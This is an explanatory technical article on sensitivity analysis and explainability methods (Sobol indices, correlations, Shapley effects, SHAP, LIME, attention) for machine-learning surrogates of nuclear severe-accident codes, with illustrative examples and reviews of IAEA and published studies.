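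For p inputs, this takes N(p + 2) runs. With N = 1,000 and ten inputs, that is 12,000 runs, or about 42 days on 59 processors at five hours per run (illustrative figures). *Sobol' Matrices For Multi-Output Models With Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) says that accurate indices for a single output may need more than 10,000 samples. Small indices are especially hard to estimate, and *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method* (2013) notes that their estimates can be negative.

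With a surrogate, these runs take very little computing time. With polynomial chaos, the analyst can calculate the sensitivity indices and the variance directly from the coefficients, without sampling, as *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) explains.

### What an analyst can learn from the indices

Analysts most often use sensitivity analysis on a surrogate to rank inputs by how much they contribute to the output's variance. If three of 20 inputs account for nearly all of that variance, better data on the other 17 will hardly reduce it.

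The analysis can also expose a dependence that contradicts known physics. A sensitivity index doesn't show whether the output rises or falls with an input, so the analyst should plot the average output against each important input. If the calculated time to core damage increases with decay heat, something is probably wrong with the surrogate, the inputs or the code. A few runs of the original code along the curve will show whether the surrogate is responsible. Mattie and colleagues similarly check their statistical results for MELCOR by following individual runs through the accident and asking whether the physics explains the trend.

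Sensitivity indices can show where more training runs are needed. If several networks trained on the same runs fit the test data equally well but rank the inputs differently, there are too few runs to determine the ranking. The developer can then add runs that vary the inputs whose ranks differ.

Finally, the analyst can compare the surrogate's indices with estimates from the original code, which don't require the full sampling design. With 200 random code runs, for example, the analyst can sort the runs by one input, split them into ten groups of 20, and divide the variance of the ten average outputs by the total output variance. This gives a rough first-order index for that input. An input with no effect will still score about 0.05, because averages of 20 runs vary by chance.

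*A sampling method based on highest density regions* (2025) makes a more thorough comparison by measuring how far a surrogate's total indices are from reference values. Both sets of indices come from random samples, so part of the difference is noise. If the difference is larger than noise could produce, the surrogate has a fault that a good average score may have hidden.

### A surrogate that missed the jump

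Suppose that none of the training runs for the function with the cliff edge has x₂ above 0.98. With 50 random runs, the chance of this is 36 percent. The output then equals x₁ in every training run, and a surrogate that fits them perfectly will probably be ŷ = x₁. Its indices are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the analyst would conclude that x₂, which is responsible for 85 percent of the function's variance, has no effect.

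Sampling the surrogate more does not correct the error it introduces into a sensitivity index. Janon, Nodet and Prieur (2011), in *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels*, distinguish sampling error, which comes from using a finite number of samples, from the error caused by replacing the code. As the sample grows, the estimate converges to the surrogate's index, which may differ from the code's. Analysts usually compute the confidence interval by bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the existing results and recalculating the index. If every result comes from the surrogate, the interval accounts only for sampling error and can narrow around the wrong value.

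An index can also be nearly right when the surrogate's predictions are poor, so checking the indices doesn't replace testing the predictions. Suppose one training run does fall beyond the jump, and a smooth surrogate turns the jump into a ramp that rises from 0 at x₂ = 0.9 to 5 at x₂ = 1. The index of x₂ is then 0.90, close to the true 0.85, but just below x₂ = 0.98 the surrogate's output is too high by 4.

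The remedy is to run more cases with the original code. With 200 new random runs, the chance of missing the jump again is about 2 percent. Sorting these runs into ten groups by x₂ would typically give x₂ an index of about 0.2. That is far too low, because the jump affects only a fifth of the highest group, but it clearly contradicts the surrogate's index of zero. The analyst could then plot the runs against x₂ and see the jump.

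### How far the surrogate's indices can be wrong

Test runs can also put a limit on the error. If a surrogate's output does not depend on an input at all, every change that this input causes in the code's output is surrogate error. The input's true total index can therefore be no larger than the surrogate's squared error divided by the code's variance, which is 1 − Q²:

Sₜᵢ ≤ 1 − Q²

For the surrogate that missed the jump, the average squared error over all inputs is 5² × 0.02 = 0.5, so Q² is 1 − 0.5/0.573 ≈ 0.13 and the limit is 0.87. The true index of 0.85 is just below this limit. But the analyst has to estimate Q² from test runs, and if none of those runs samples the jump, the estimated Q² will be 1 and the limit will wrongly come out as zero.

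For an input that the surrogate does use, let S̃ᵢ be the surrogate's first-order index and let δ = √(1 − Q²). If the surrogate's output has the same variance as the code's, the square root of the code's index lies within δ of the square root of the surrogate's:

√S̃ᵢ − δ ≤ √Sᵢ ≤ √S̃ᵢ + δ

With a Q² of 0.99, δ is 0.1, so a surrogate index of 0.25 is compatible with a code index anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36. These are worst-case limits, but they show that even a surrogate with an excellent Q² may not reliably rank two inputs with similar indices. *Sensitivity-Aware Surrogate Modeling with Random Feature Expansions* (2026) also proves a bound on the difference between the surrogate's indices and the code's.

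A surrogate can give stronger guarantees if it has a proven error limit for every input. The reduced-basis method provides such a limit for some kinds of equations. It solves the code's own equations using combinations of a few stored solutions, and calculates the limit from how badly the approximate solution violates those equations. Janon and colleagues used these limits to account for surrogate error in the sensitivity indices, in an example that ran nearly six times faster than the original model. In the 1,000-sample benchmark in *Goal-oriented error estimation for the reduced basis method*, the surrogate added very little uncertainty to the indices compared with sampling error. But a neural network fitted to code runs has no equations to check its answer against, so a developer cannot obtain an error limit this way.

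A Bayesian analysis calculates the sensitivity indices of many surrogates that fit the training runs and reports their spread. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) argues that this makes sensitivity analysis defensible even when the surrogate's accuracy is uncertain. But these surrogates, like the networks in a deep ensemble, can all miss the same jump and all give an index near zero for x₂.

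When the output is a whole temperature history instead of a single number, analysts often compress it into a few basic curves before calculating the indices. This compression can introduce a further error, which *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) lists alongside sampling error and surrogate error.

### Correlations and one-at-a-time changes

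Most severe accident analysts use measures that need less computation and can be calculated from the same few dozen or few hundred runs as the uncertainty analysis. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the input and output follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values to measure how consistently the output rises or falls with the input, whatever the shape of the curve. Kendall's correlation also uses ranks but compares pairs of runs. A partial correlation first removes the effects of the other inputs.

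These measures can rank inputs wrongly even when they come from the original code. For the function with the jump, their exact values are:

| Measure (illustrative function) | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol index of the code | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Pearson correlation with the code's output | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Spearman correlation with the code's output | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Sobol index of the surrogate that missed the jump | 1 | 0 |

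The Pearson correlation between x₂ and the output is low because a straight line fits a jump poorly. The Spearman correlation is even lower because ranks discard the size of the jump. The 2 percent of runs beyond the jump take the highest ranks, and those ranks are the same whether their outputs are 5 or 500 higher than the rest.

In one-at-a-time variation, the analyst starts from a base case and changes one input at a time. If the base case is x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and the analyst moves each input to 0.05 and then 0.95, y changes by 0.9 in total with x₁ and not at all with x₂. The method takes only a few runs and makes effects easy to trace, but it cannot detect interactions between inputs, and it can miss a jump that lies beyond the chosen values.

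### The IAEA project on severe accident codes

In 2019 the IAEA launched a five-year project on uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for severe accident codes, involving 22 institutions from 18 countries. *Overview and Main Results of the IAEA CRP I31033* (Gabrielli, Jevremovic and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's two exercises. In one, four teams simulated the QUENCH-06 experiment with 23 uncertain inputs. Three teams used Pearson and Spearman correlations. Only the Russian institute IBRAE calculated Sobol indices, from 1,000 runs of its code SOCRAT. With the sampling design described above, 1,000 runs and 23 inputs would leave 40 runs in each set.

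In the other exercise, teams analyzed accidents at whole plants. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses for Postulated Severe Accidents*, by Ahn, Mezio and colleagues, reports results from seven institutions for pressurized water reactors and small modular reactors. The table covers the six institutions that analyzed an accident that progressed to core damage.

| Institution | Code | Runs | Failed runs | Measures |
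|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNPER, Pakistan | MELCOR | 2,800 random | 252 | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall |
| KAERI, South Korea | MELCOR | 200 random | about 50 | Pearson, Spearman, two rank regression measures |
| KAERI, South Korea | MAAP | 200 random | 2 | Same as above |
| KINS, South Korea | MELCOR with COOLAP | 100 Latin hypercube | 8 | Pearson, Spearman |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, China | MELCOR | 120 Latin hypercube | None reported | Pearson, Spearman, partial, partial rank |
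| CNEA, Argentina | MELCOR | 73 random | 13 | Pearson, Spearman, partial, partial rank |
| ENSO, Spain | RELAP/SCDAPSIM | 59 random | 16 | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall |

Decay heat was the most influential input in most of the studies, and the different measures usually gave that same result, but their results differed for the other inputs. In CNEA's 59 successful runs of a small pipe break, the zirconium oxidation rate had a Pearson correlation of −0.05 with the time at which the core starts to degrade, but a partial rank correlation of −0.71. On the scale that Ahn and colleagues use, the first is "little or no relationship" and the second is "very strong".

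Both figures can be right. Decay heat had a Pearson correlation of −0.989 with the same output, so it accounted for about 98 percent of that output's variance (0.989²). The oxidation rate had a consistent effect on the remaining 2 percent, which the partial correlation measures. An engineer who wants to narrow the overall uncertainty should use the Pearson figure here. The partial figure is more useful for checking whether the oxidation model behaves as expected.

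In ENSO's study of a power failure, the Pearson and Kendall correlations between decay heat and the time from cladding overheating to vessel rupture had opposite signs, at +0.30 and −0.22. Both passed the usual test of statistical significance. The positive sign is suspect because more decay heat should make the vessel fail sooner, and decay heat had a correlation of −0.76 with the timing of the preceding event, core collapse. Several runs had crashed or ended before the vessel ruptured. A few outliers may have raised the Pearson correlation, which is much more sensitive to them than a rank measure like Kendall's.

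Ahn and colleagues suggest a weighted average of several measures when there is no reason to prefer one. Here, an equal average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall figures is −0.05, from which a reader could conclude that decay heat hardly matters and miss the contradiction between the measures. It is better to report the measures separately and look at the runs that produce any disagreement.

With only 59 runs, any single correlation between about −0.26 and +0.26 is compatible with no relationship. Wilks's formula justifies using 59 runs to estimate an upper bound, but not to rank inputs.

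### Surrogates built with alternating conditional expectations

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that correlation measures are often of limited use for severe accident codes, where effects can be strongly nonlinear or change direction. One of the alternatives they mention is a surrogate based on the alternating conditional expectation (ACE) algorithm. It looks for curves θ and φ₁ to φₚ that make

θ(Y) ≈ φ₁(X₁) + φ₂(X₂) + … + φₚ(Xₚ)

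as accurate as possible. The algorithm adjusts one curve at a time while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. The analyst does not have to decide in advance whether an effect is linear or quadratic, and can see its shape by plotting the curve. Ahn, Chung and Lee, in *A Statistical Uncertainty Assessment on a LOFT L2-5 LBLOCA PCT*, had already applied the method to peak cladding temperature in a large pipe break.

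*ACE surrogate Model–Based uncertainty and sensitivity analysis methods for severe accident codes* (2024) found that the ACE surrogate performed much better than the reference cases on the coefficient of determination R² (the share of variance the fit explains) and the normalized root-mean-square error. It concludes that the surrogate gives more robust insight into how the inputs relate to the figures of merit.

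A better fit supports the ranking, but only if the analyst measures it on unseen runs and on the figure of merit itself, not on its transformed version. For example, if y = (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), then log|y| is exactly the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, so the transformed fit is perfect. But the analyst cannot recover the sign of y from log|y|. The algorithm also cannot find a jump that no run contains.

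Other surrogate-based rankings have similar limits. In *Feasibility Study of XAI Application to Severe Accident Uncertainty Analysis*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that eight of the ten leading inputs for vessel failure in MAAP were the same whether they used Pearson correlations or a surrogate. They had only 100 code runs for training and enlarged the set with weighted averages of existing runs. These averages add no new information about the code and can make an abrupt change in its output look gradual.

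### Fixed inputs, missing physics and assumed ranges

An input that the analyst holds fixed has no index, however important it is. The Shanghai team studied hydrogen production with no relief valve opened and then with one, two or three open. The leading input was different each time:

| Relief valves opened | Leading input for hydrogen produced in the vessel |
|---|---|
| None | Temperature that an oxidized fuel rod can withstand |
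| One | Porosity of the debris |
| Two | Zirconium oxidation rate at high temperature |
| Three | Temperature at which the vessel's lower head or its penetrations fail |

A study of only the one-valve case would not have shown that the ranking depends on the number of valves. An analyst should list the fixed inputs next to the sensitivity indices, vary each fixed input in a few runs of the original code, and add those that matter to the surrogate's inputs. If the surrogate's training runs all used the same value for an input, the developer needs new runs that vary it before adding it.

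Sobol indices also cannot reveal missing physics, because they divide up the variance of the calculated output, and a phenomenon that the code leaves out contributes nothing to that variance. In IBRAE's simulations of QUENCH-06, the average calculated mass of hydrogen was 37.1 g, 4 percent above the measured 35.7 g. But for the hydrogen released during flooding, the code calculated 2.6 g, compared with a measured 3.8 g. Indices from the same runs would divide up the spread around 2.6 g without showing that the value may be too low. Only the comparison with the measurement shows that possibility, and its uncertainty of 89 percent is too large to prove a fault in the physics.

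Comparing two codes can help where there is no experiment. KAERI ran MELCOR and MAAP for the same plant and accidents. Their results agreed on the general course of the accidents and the importance of decay heat, but their predictions of flammable gas differed significantly. No sensitivity index calculated within either code could have revealed this difference. If the choice of model is an input, as in the Sequoyah study, it has its own index.

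The indices also depend on the ranges and distributions the analyst assumes. If y = x₁ + x₂ and both inputs have the same range, each has an index of 0.5. Doubling the range of x₁ quadruples its variance, and the indices become 0.8 and 0.2, even though the function has not changed. In the example with the jump, an analyst who assumed x₂ never exceeds 0.97 would get indices of 1 and 0 from the original code as well.

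The shape of an input's distribution can also affect the results. When the Shanghai team replaced a normal distribution for debris porosity with a uniform one, porosity became more strongly correlated with hydrogen production. With one valve open, the 5th to 95th percentile range of hydrogen produced in the vessel widened from 252–488 kg to 241–525 kg. CNEA made a similar change to its inputs and found little effect on the extreme results.

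Ahn and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with other distributions for the most influential inputs. This takes little computation with a surrogate, provided the new distributions stay within its permitted input range. If the ranking changes between two equally defensible distributions, the analyst should report both rankings.

### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

The simple division of variance works only if the inputs are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that y = x₁ + x₂, where each input has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The output's variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. Knowing x₁ also reveals a lot about x₂, so each input has a first-order index of 0.9. But once x₂ is known, little uncertainty about x₁ remains, so each total index is only 0.1. The first-order indices add up to 1.8 and the total indices to 0.2, so neither set divides the variance into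 shares.

Shapley effects restore a division that adds up to 1. They use a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of a joint effort. The analyst places the inputs in some order, adds them one by one, and records how much more of the variance each one explains when it joins those before it. An input's Shapley effect is the average of its contributions over all possible orders. For two inputs,

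Sh₁ = ½[S₁ + (1 − S₂)]

In the example, x₁ explains 0.9 of the variance if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its effect is the average, 0.5. The effect of x₂ is also 0.5.

This is a sensible way to share the variance, but it does not reveal cause and effect. Suppose the code's output were just x₁, and x₂ were still correlated with x₁. Then x₂ would have a Shapley effect of 0.32, even though the code never uses it and changing it alone would not change the output. The total index of x₂ would be 0, so the analyst should report total indices alongside Shapley effects. Shapley effects also take a lot of computation. Ten inputs form 1,024 groups (counting the empty one), and the analyst has to find the variance explained by each group or sample the possible orders of the inputs, which usually requires a surrogate. SHAP, a method for explaining single predictions, uses the same averaging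 rule.

Correlated inputs cause another problem when the analysis runs on a surrogate. The usual sampling design swaps the values of one input between runs, which can create combinations that never occur, such as the steam at 2 MPa and 320 °C that no training run contained. Mattie and colleagues similarly warn that MELCOR input distributions that are reasonable individually can produce physically impossible combinations. The analyst should draw each swapped value from its distribution given the other inputs, and count how many of the sampled inputs the surrogate's range check rejects. *A sampling method based on highest density regions* uses Kucherenko indices, which are designed for correlated inputs.

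### When the safety limit matters more than the variance

An input can cause most of the variance and still contribute little to breaches of the limit. Suppose the peak cladding temperature is 1,000 °C, plus a contribution from decay heat spread evenly between −100 and +100 °C, plus 150 °C if a valve sticks, which happens in 1 percent of cases. The limit is 1,204 °C. The temperature never exceeds 1,100 °C unless the valve sticks. If it sticks, the temperature exceeds the limit when decay heat contributes more than 54 °C, so the overall probability of a breach is 0.23 percent.

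The analyst can apply the same index formulas to an output that is 1 if the temperature exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise:

| Index (illustrative) | Decay heat | Stuck valve |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, first-order | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Limit exceeded, first-order | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Limit exceeded, total | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Decay heat seems to be almost the only input that matters for the temperature. The valve has the largest sensitivity indices for the limit, and the high total indices show that a breach requires contributions from both the valve and decay heat.

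Marrel and colleagues use a surrogate to answer this kind of question in a method they call ICSCREAM. They applied it to two pipe breaks in a pressurized water reactor, simulated with CATHARE2. One study had 96 uncertain inputs and 889 code runs, and the other had 97 inputs and 1,000 runs. In each, they looked for the values of certain scenario inputs, such as the break size, that make a high peak cladding temperature most likely while the other inputs remain uncertain. They defined "high" as the hottest 10 percent of runs, with a threshold of about 673 °C in one study and 672 °C in the other.

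Marrel and colleagues first tested whether each input was statistically independent of the temperature, using a measure that can detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships. They then repeated the test with whether the temperature exceeded the threshold in place of the temperature itself. In the study with 889 runs, this second test showed that two more inputs were very influential, the residual power and the behavior of the pumps when steam and water mix. Slightly more than 20 inputs passed the screening in each study, and they fitted a Gaussian process mainly to those inputs.

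The surrogate's error then enters the result directly. For a given setting of the scenario inputs, the probability of exceeding the threshold q is the average, over the other inputs, of

1 − Φ((q − m) / s)

where m is the surrogate's prediction, s is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the surrogate predicts 660 °C with a standard deviation of 20 °C and the threshold is 673 °C (illustrative figures), this counts as a 26 percent chance of exceeding it. Using the prediction alone would count it as zero.

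In the study with 889 runs, the worst combination was a break of 3.57 inches with the pumps stopping after about 908 seconds, which gave a 55 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. Both values lie near the middle of their ranges, so an analyst who tested only the largest and smallest breaks would have missed the combination. The result makes physical sense, because the pumps must run longer for a smaller break to lose the same amount of water. In the other study, the probability rose and fell several times as fuel burn-up increased, but a plot of the code runs did not show this pattern.

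The surrogates were only moderately accurate, with a Q² of about 0.8, so by the limit given earlier an omitted input could account for up to 20 percent of the variance. Marrel and colleagues added all the remaining inputs and found no improvement, and they suspect that abrupt changes in the code's behavior explain part of the unexplained variance. They also report that the surrogates classified 94 and 93 percent of cases correctly. If those figures cover all the runs, they are only 3 to 4 percentage points better than calling every run mild, which would be right 90 percent of the time.

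Marrel and colleagues also warn that, with too few runs, the screening can miss an input that has little effect overall but matters a great deal in combination with a scenario input. This risk grows as the threshold rises. Among 1,000 runs, 100 lie above a threshold set at the hottest 10 percent, but only about one would lie above a limit that the code exceeds in 0.1 percent of cases, leaving almost no data for the screening test. The study had to rely on a fixed batch of CATHARE2 runs, but an analyst who can run the code again should add runs close to the actual safety limit before trusting a ranking there.

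## Explaining the surrogate's outputs to a reviewer

Sensitivity indices describe how the inputs affect the output across all the accidents in a study. A reviewer may also ask why the surrogate predicted a peak cladding temperature of 1,100 °C in one accident. Several methods will produce an answer, usually a ranking of the inputs. But the ranking describes the surrogate, and it applies to the original code only if the code responds to those inputs in the same way.

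### What reviewers mean by explainability

People use "explainability" for three demands. They may want reasons for an output, such as which inputs made a predicted temperature high. They may want to know whether the surrogate is consistent with known physics, for example whether it conserves mass and predicts hotter fuel when decay heat increases. Or they may want traceability, so that someone else can find the training runs, code version and network behind a result and reproduce it.

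A surrogate can satisfy one of these demands and fail the others. A result is fully traceable if the developer has archived every run and weight, even when nobody can say why the network produced it. A prediction can also come with a clear chart of reasons and still violate conservation of energy.

Regulators ask most clearly for traceability, through their rules on documentation and version control. In its guide to validating codes, the UK ONR also asks for evidence on the physics, including conservation checks. The demand for reasons behind an output appears mainly in discussions of AI, where it is more a concern than a requirement. In their joint paper, which has no regulatory force, the CNSC, ONR and US NRC write that it is "not currently feasible" to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. They recommend using the simplest suitable technology, so that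 engineers can analyze how it fails, and writing documentation that users, developers and regulators can all understand.

The NRC's list of eight gaps in its guidance includes special computations but has no category for explainability. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), the agency's Matt Dennis says that the regulations are flexible enough for AI, but that "it gets a little more nuanced" when it comes to verifying explainability.

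Traceability is the easiest demand to meet. Jeong and colleagues, for example, published their programs and trained networks and offer the MAAP data on request, so a reviewer can rerun a prediction and, with the data, repeat the training. But a document on ONR's website describes a lack of "traceability of design intent" in AI systems. In ordinary software, a reviewer can follow a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, whereas no single weight in a neural network implements the requirement that steam must cool the cladding less well than water.

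### SHAP with two inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the best-known method for explaining individual predictions. It divides the difference between a prediction and a reference value among the inputs, using the same averaging rule as Shapley effects.

Suppose a surrogate predicts 900 °C for a reference accident and 1,100 °C for the accident under review, which has a larger break and a longer pump delay. With only the larger break, it predicts 980 °C. With only the longer delay, it predicts 950 °C. (All four temperatures are illustrative.) SHAP changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order:

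| Order of the changes | Break size adds | Pump delay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Break size, then delay | 80 °C | 120 °C |
| Delay, then break size | 150 °C | 50 °C |
| Average (SHAP value) | 115 °C | 85 °C |

The two SHAP values add up to the full difference of 200 °C. Made separately, the changes add only 80 and 50 °C. The other 70 °C arises only when both changes are present, and SHAP assigns half of it to each input. An engineer who reads "the delay added 85 °C" could wrongly conclude that shortening the delay to its reference value would lower the temperature by 85 °C. The surrogate predicts a drop of 120 °C, from 1,100 to 980 °C.

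For m inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and f(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes the first bracket as the probability that a random order places exactly the inputs in S before input i. With two inputs, both possible groups have a weight of ½, as in the table.

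A neural network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP programs usually take the missing values from many training runs, calculate a prediction for each, and average the results. The reference value is an average over those runs, so the explanation depends on which runs the developer chooses. *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning*, a 2025 study of a surrogate for a satellite radiation code, applied SHAP separately to 1,000 clear and 1,000 cloudy pixels because clouds have a large effect. An accident analyst could similarly use separate references for covered and uncovered fuel.

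LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) perturbs the inputs around one case, runs the surrogate on the perturbed inputs, and fits a simple model, normally linear, to the outputs. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (2026) contrasts LIME's assumption that the surrogate is locally linear with SHAP's requirement that contributions add up to the prediction. Near a cliff edge, a linear model fits badly, and LIME's explanation can change with the size of the perturbation.

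### Explanations built on impossible inputs

Filling in missing inputs from other runs can create states that cannot exist. Suppose a surrogate receives the pressure and temperature of boiling water. Half of its training runs are at 2 MPa and 212 °C and the other half at 15 MPa and 342 °C. Network A has learned to use only the pressure, and network B only the temperature:

| Input (illustrative outputs, kW) | Network A | Network B |
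|---|---|---|
| 2 MPa, 212 °C | 50 | 50 |
| 15 MPa, 342 °C | 100 | 100 |
| 15 MPa, 212 °C | 100 | 50 |
| 2 MPa, 342 °C | 50 | 100 |

Both networks match the code perfectly in the first two states. The other two states cannot occur in boiling water, but SHAP still uses them to explain the output of 100 kW, which is 25 kW above the average. It attributes the whole 25 kW to pressure for network A and to temperature for network B. Each explanation is faithful to its network, and a reviewer cannot use the original code to decide which is better because the code has no results for the impossible states.

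An alternative is to draw the missing value only from runs that resemble the known one. All the states are then possible, and each input gets 12.5 kW in both networks. However, network A's temperature gets half the credit even though the network does not use it.

Saves, Palar and colleagues warn in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) that equally accurate surrogates can rely on entirely different logic, so engineers may base decisions on a quirk of the algorithm. They recommend comparing the explanations from several surrogates. However, networks trained on the same runs can all learn the same shortcut.

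A partial dependence plot has the same weakness. It shows how the average prediction changes with one input:

PD(x₁) = average of f(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) over the training runs' values of x₂ to xₘ

The analyst sets x₁ to the same value in every run, whatever the other inputs are, which may again produce impossible states. The average can also hide opposite effects. If opening a valve earlier lowers the temperature by 60 °C in half the accidents and raises it by 60 °C in the rest, the plot is flat. Drawing a separate curve for each run, known as an individual conditional expectation plot, reveals both effects but uses the same artificial inputs.

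### What attention weights show

Attention is part of some neural networks, so its weights are available without a separate method. For a network that reads a series of past states, each state t gets a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1, and in a simple design the network's output is

y = Σ αₜ(zₜ·w) + b

where zₜ is a list of numbers that the network has calculated for state t, and w and b are the same for every state. A state therefore contributes the product of its weight and zₜ·w. If one state has a weight of 0.9 and zₜ·w is 1, it contributes 0.9. Another with a weight of only 0.1 contributes 5 if zₜ·w is 50. Reading the weights as importance assumes that the second factor is similar for all states.

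Jeong and colleagues examined attention in their MAAP surrogate over 42 test accidents. In the median accident, one set of weights inside the network's layers was highest for the most recent state in about 95 percent of steps. A reviewer can infer that these layers rely mostly on the present, but cannot learn from the weights why the temperature is rising. The network's window of ten states spans only 2.25 hours, so the weights cannot identify a pump failure ten hours earlier as the cause.

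A second set of weights, which directly combines the states for the prediction, tended to be higher when the plant was changing quickly. The rank correlation between these weights and the rate of change was positive in 38 of the 42 accidents, but its median was only 0.27. These results come from an earlier version of the network, not the retrained one that Jeong and colleagues prefer. Jeong and colleagues call the results "descriptive evidence" because researchers still dispute whether attention explains a network's output.

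### Explanations in nuclear accident studies

*An Interpretable Time Series Data Prediction Framework for Severe Accidents* (2023) describes GRUS, an early use of SHAP on a network that forecasts severe accidents. The data came from MAAP5 simulations of a coolant pipe break and a steam pipe break, each with a 0.5 m² opening. Correlations, a feature score and expert judgment were used to reduce 116 recorded quantities to 25. A recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, used the previous 50 steps to predict the next value of the pressurizer pressure or the coolant flow. Its average error was below 0.06 percent in both accidents.

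For the steam pipe break, the most important input to the predicted coolant flow was the coolant flow itself, which makes sense for a forecast one step ahead but explains little about the accident. SHAP also showed that warmer air at the top of the containment raised the predicted flow. The paper attributes this to a chain of effects through the coolant temperature and the control system. A simpler explanation is that the broken pipe both heats the air and changes the flow. Running MAAP with stronger containment cooling could have tested the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

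The paper also gives a physical reason why colder water in the cold pipe should increase the flow. But one passage says the temperature's SHAP value falls as the water gets colder, and another says it falls as the water gets warmer. One could find a plausible physical reason for either result, so finding one does not test whether the result is correct.

Joo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Study of Applying an Explainable AI (XAI) Model*, made a more systematic comparison. They trained attention-based networks on MAAP simulations of the same type of cooling-water accident that Jeong and colleagues later used. They used 80 percent of the 12,121 simulated accidents for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for testing. Ten networks each predicted one plant variable from the five previous states. Their average root-mean-square error was 50 percent higher than that of an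 earlier network without attention.

Joo and colleagues checked the explanations by comparing the attention weights with mutual information calculated from the MAAP data. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers was between 0.77 and 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. Joo and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks learned which variables matter.

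The measure is too lenient to support that conclusion. Suppose five of ten variables have a share of 0.15 each and the other five a share of 0.05. Equal attention to all ten would score 0.89 without ranking them, and the reverse ranking would still score 0.6. In the study, most networks gave the vessel's water level more than twice the weight implied by its mutual information. The predictions of water level and core exit temperature scored above 0.9 for similarity but had the largest errors. Mutual information also measures association, so even perfect agreement would not show how MAAP responds when one variable changes.

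The third application replaces a closure relation. In *Deep learning for safety assessment of nuclear power reactors*, Ayodeji, Amidu and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict eddy viscosity, the extra mixing that turbulence causes in a flow. It replaced the Spalart-Allmaras model, which solves an additional differential equation for eddy viscosity. The network had five hidden layers of 60 units and was trained on 205,390 data points from ten simulations of air flowing over a step at 40 to 49 m/s. At 44.2 m/s, the flow solver converged in 1,990 iterations with the network and 17,800 with the original model. The velocities and eddy viscosities from the two matched closely, but this test speed lies between two training speeds.

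SHAP ranked the cell's two coordinates above the flow velocities. This ranking is useful to a reviewer because it suggests the network has partly memorized a map of this particular duct and may fail in another. But the SHAP calculation combines one cell's horizontal position with another's vertical position, which can place a point inside the solid step.

Ayodeji and colleagues state that the step height was fixed at 1.27 cm. Its SHAP value should therefore be zero, because replacing it with its value from another run changes nothing. Yet SHAP ranked the step height above the vertical velocity, and LIME gave it a substantial weight. Either the network received different data from those described, or the explanation is faulty.

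None of these studies reports checking the explanation by changing an input and rerunning the original code:

| Study | Original code or model | Explanation | Evidence offered for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRUS | MAAP5 | SHAP | Physical reasoning |
| Joo and colleagues | MAAP | Attention | Mutual information in the MAAP data |
| Ayodeji and colleagues | Spalart-Allmaras | SHAP and LIME | None beyond the accuracy of the outputs |
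| Jeong and colleagues | MAAP | Attention | Correlation with the plant's rate of change |

### Checking an explanation with the original code

If a surrogate is wrong about the plant, an accurate explanation of its outputs will be wrong about the plant too, because the explanation cannot recover what the surrogate left out. For the surrogate that missed the jump in x₂, SHAP would correctly assign x₂ zero contribution to every prediction, although x₂ causes 85 percent of the variance in the true function. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) makes the related point that a surrogate always has lower fidelity than the model that generated it, because it discards some of that model's physical detail.

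LIME adds another approximation, since its linear model approximates the surrogate, which approximates the code. Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted simple models to neural networks and found that a simple model could closely match a network's predictions yet lose the accuracy that made the network worth using. In several cases the simple models did worse than linear models fitted directly to the data. A high score for agreement with the surrogate is therefore not evidence about how the code behaves.

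But a surrogate's developer has an advantage over someone explaining a medical diagnosis or a loan decision. There, nobody can replay the case with one fact changed. The original code can be rerun with the same accident and a different pump delay. For the two-input example, the complete check takes four runs:

| Accident (illustrative, °C) | Surrogate | Original code |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 900 | 905 |
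| Larger break only | 980 | 990 |
| Longer delay only | 950 | 910 |
| Both changes | 1,100 | 1,105 |
| SHAP value of break size | 115 | 140 |
| SHAP value of pump delay | 85 | 60 |

The surrogate's prediction for the accident under review is only 5 °C too low, but the surrogate overestimates the effect of the delay. The code runs show that the cause is a 40 °C error in its prediction for the accident with only the longer delay. The developer would not have found this error by testing only the accident under review.

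With ten inputs and a single reference accident, the full calculation takes 1,024 code runs, or almost four days on 59 processors at five hours per run. Averaging over 100 reference accidents would take about a year. A faster check varies the three leading inputs separately and the other seven as a group, which takes 16 runs. The developer should also rerun some cases after changing an input that supposedly has no effect, because missing an influential input is more dangerous than ranking the leading ones in the wrong order.

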